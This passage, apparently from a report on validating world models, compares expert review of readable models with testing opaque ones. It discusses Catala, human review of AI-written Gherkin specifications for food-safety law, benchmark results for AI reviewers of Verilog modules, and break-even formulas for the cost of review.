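Software could show the tank's operator a case in which the power fails at 900 litres and the tank still holds 900 litres half an hour later. She would reject it without having to read a rule. The same case could expose the same error in a neural network, as long as the network had an input for the power supply. Examples make validation easier for both kinds of model, but a readable model still has some advantage because its rules help in choosing which cases to show.

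### Reading the code together

An expert can also avoid learning the notation by working with someone who knows it. Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed the programming language Catala (2021) for this kind of collaboration on laws such as tax codes. The programmer places each piece of code directly below the passage of law it implements, and a lawyer and a programmer go through the law and the code together. When the designers applied Catala to French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

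This arrangement suits legal texts that amount to a calculation, because each line of code can be checked against the law. A world model often has no such text to check against. The operator and the engineer could still read the tank rules together, and she could ask what "the valve shuts" covers. But the method requires paying two professionals for every hour of reading, so it saves money only if they find errors that each would have missed alone, or read much faster together.

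### Reviewing what an AI system wrote

The food-safety study shows how easily reviewers can approve a draft. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 turned 30 legal provisions into 60 specifications in Gherkin, a format that states each scenario as "given this situation, when this happens, then the system must do that". In 120 reviews, the students rated the specifications mostly or fully complete 94% of the time and mostly or fully clear every time. In 92% of the reviews, they thought the draft would save at least a significant amount of time.

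Their written comments were less favourable. Of 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems, and 25 concerned something missing from the specification. One provision requires inspectors to calculate the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20°C. The AI-written version instead had the system refuse to record a measurement until the liquid was at 20°C. One reviewer noted that it makes more sense to measure the liquid at its current temperature and adjust the volume. Another specification left out the bilingual "Imported by" wording that the law requires on some labels.

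Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most serious risk, because software that omits a legal requirement can pass all its tests and fail only in use. People are quicker to suspect invented content, since they expect language models to make things up.

The reviewers were software students who knew Gherkin and were not required to be experts in food safety. The study also had no reference answer, so it can't show how many omissions the students missed. Hassani and colleagues report no statistically reliable differences between the two reviewers in each pair, but they tested whether one reviewer scored consistently higher than the other. Two people can disagree about many specifications and still have similar scores overall. Reviewers called three of the 60 specifications implausible, and both members of the pair agreed on only one of those.

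### AI reviewers

If experts are the bottleneck, an AI system could read the model first and pass on only the doubtful parts. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware language. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules, each with one that is correct and one that fails a simulation test. In 97 pairs, the bug was a real mistake by a language model. A reviewer saw one module and its specification, and had to decide whether the module was correct without running anything.

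Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They differed far more in how often they rejected correct modules, with rates from 2% to 59%. Some misapplied Verilog's rules, and some added timing requirements that were not in the specification.

Half of the modules in the benchmark were faulty, but a good model has few errors. The table shows the results expected for 1,000 modules, 20 of them faulty, if the measured rates stayed the same.

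| AI reviewer | Bugs caught, of 20 | Correct modules rejected, of 980 | Share of rejections that are real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 19 | 18 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 52 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 129 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19 | 283 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 576 | 3% |

If an engineer needs ten minutes to check a module, checking all 1,000 would take 167 hours. If Claude Haiku reviewed the modules first, the engineer would check only the 37 it flagged, which would take about six hours. GPT-4.1 would flag 596, which would take 99 hours to check, and the engineer would probably stop taking the warnings seriously long before the end. Both models catch nearly every bug, so a developer who looked only at missed bugs would think them equally good.

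At their best, these reviewers did far better than the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study, who approved about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. The tasks differed, but the gap is large enough to make AI review attractive wherever a written specification exists.

Some remedies for false alarms are easy to apply. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud had it trace the logic step by step and write its reasons before its verdict. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model didn't help, because the answers were nearly always identical. A vote among three models from different companies did about as well as the best single model.

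A correct verdict can still waste an engineer's time if the explanation is wrong. Across all reviewers, 94% of the explanations for real bugs named the actual defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41% of them.

Mahmud also compared real bugs with planted errors that software made by changing one operator. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Planted errors may be easier to find because they can be obvious slips in otherwise sound code, whereas a language model's own mistakes are in code that was generated to look right. Experiments that plant simple errors may therefore overestimate how well reviewers would find errors in a model written by an AI system.

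*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. AI reviewers had to list all the errors in 30 documents and pieces of code containing 150 planted errors. The findings from two reviews by the model that wrote the material matched 43% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised the figure to 57%. This is weak evidence, because Song could not verify some of the session records and matched findings to errors by location and keywords. But listing every error in a document is harder than giving a verdict on one module, and closer to what an auditor of a world model has to do.

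The chip reviewers also had a specification to compare each module with. The only module that all twelve misjudged had a specification that didn't match its reference design. A world model has to match the plant itself instead. An AI reviewer can notice that a rule contradicts the manual, or that valves of a certain type usually have springs, but someone still has to inspect the actual valve.

### Paying for a review once

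Dalrymple and colleagues expect savings from reusing specifications and verification methods, and railways come close to this kind of reuse. The rules for track data are the same across Europe, and each new line adds data to check. Lecomte and Germain point out that a company pays to write a rule once and can then apply it to every line.

Even there, the saving is limited. Of the 147 rules they took from the official specifications, only 43 can be checked from the track data they extract, and they had written 22 of those. The other 104 depend on things like how the train's computer behaves or what procedures staff follow. The reviewed rules also cover only what the data must look like. For example, they set a minimum distance between transmitters in a group but don't say where the transmitters are on a particular line. Similarly, many plants could share the tank's rule for adding inflow and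 subtracting outflow, but each would have to measure its own pump.

How soon a review pays for itself depends on how often the model changes and how much of it changes each time. Let R be the hours for the first full review, r the hours to review an update, and T the expert hours to test an opaque model after each retraining. If the opaque model also needs T hours before its first use, the readable model becomes cheaper after more than

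(R − T) / (T − r)

updates, provided that r is smaller than T. With invented figures of 400 hours for R, 10 for r and 50 for T, this is 350/40, so the readable model is cheaper from the ninth update. If each update changes so much that r rises to 45 hours, it takes more than 70 updates. XCON, with its constantly changing rules, would have been closer to the second case.

Tests of an opaque model can also be partly reused. Once experts have approved 430 examples, software can run them on every retrained network with almost no effort, and the experts need to look only at the failures. They should also add new examples occasionally, because developers may start training their networks to pass the old ones. For such tests, T could be as low as r, and the readable model might never catch up.

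A developer whose real-world trials take a million miles of driving, or a year of supervised operation at a plant, can't rerun them overnight and may have to repeat many of them after retraining the model. With a readable model, an engineer who replaces a pump at the plant can measure the new flow, change one number and keep the evidence for the rules that don't depend on that number.
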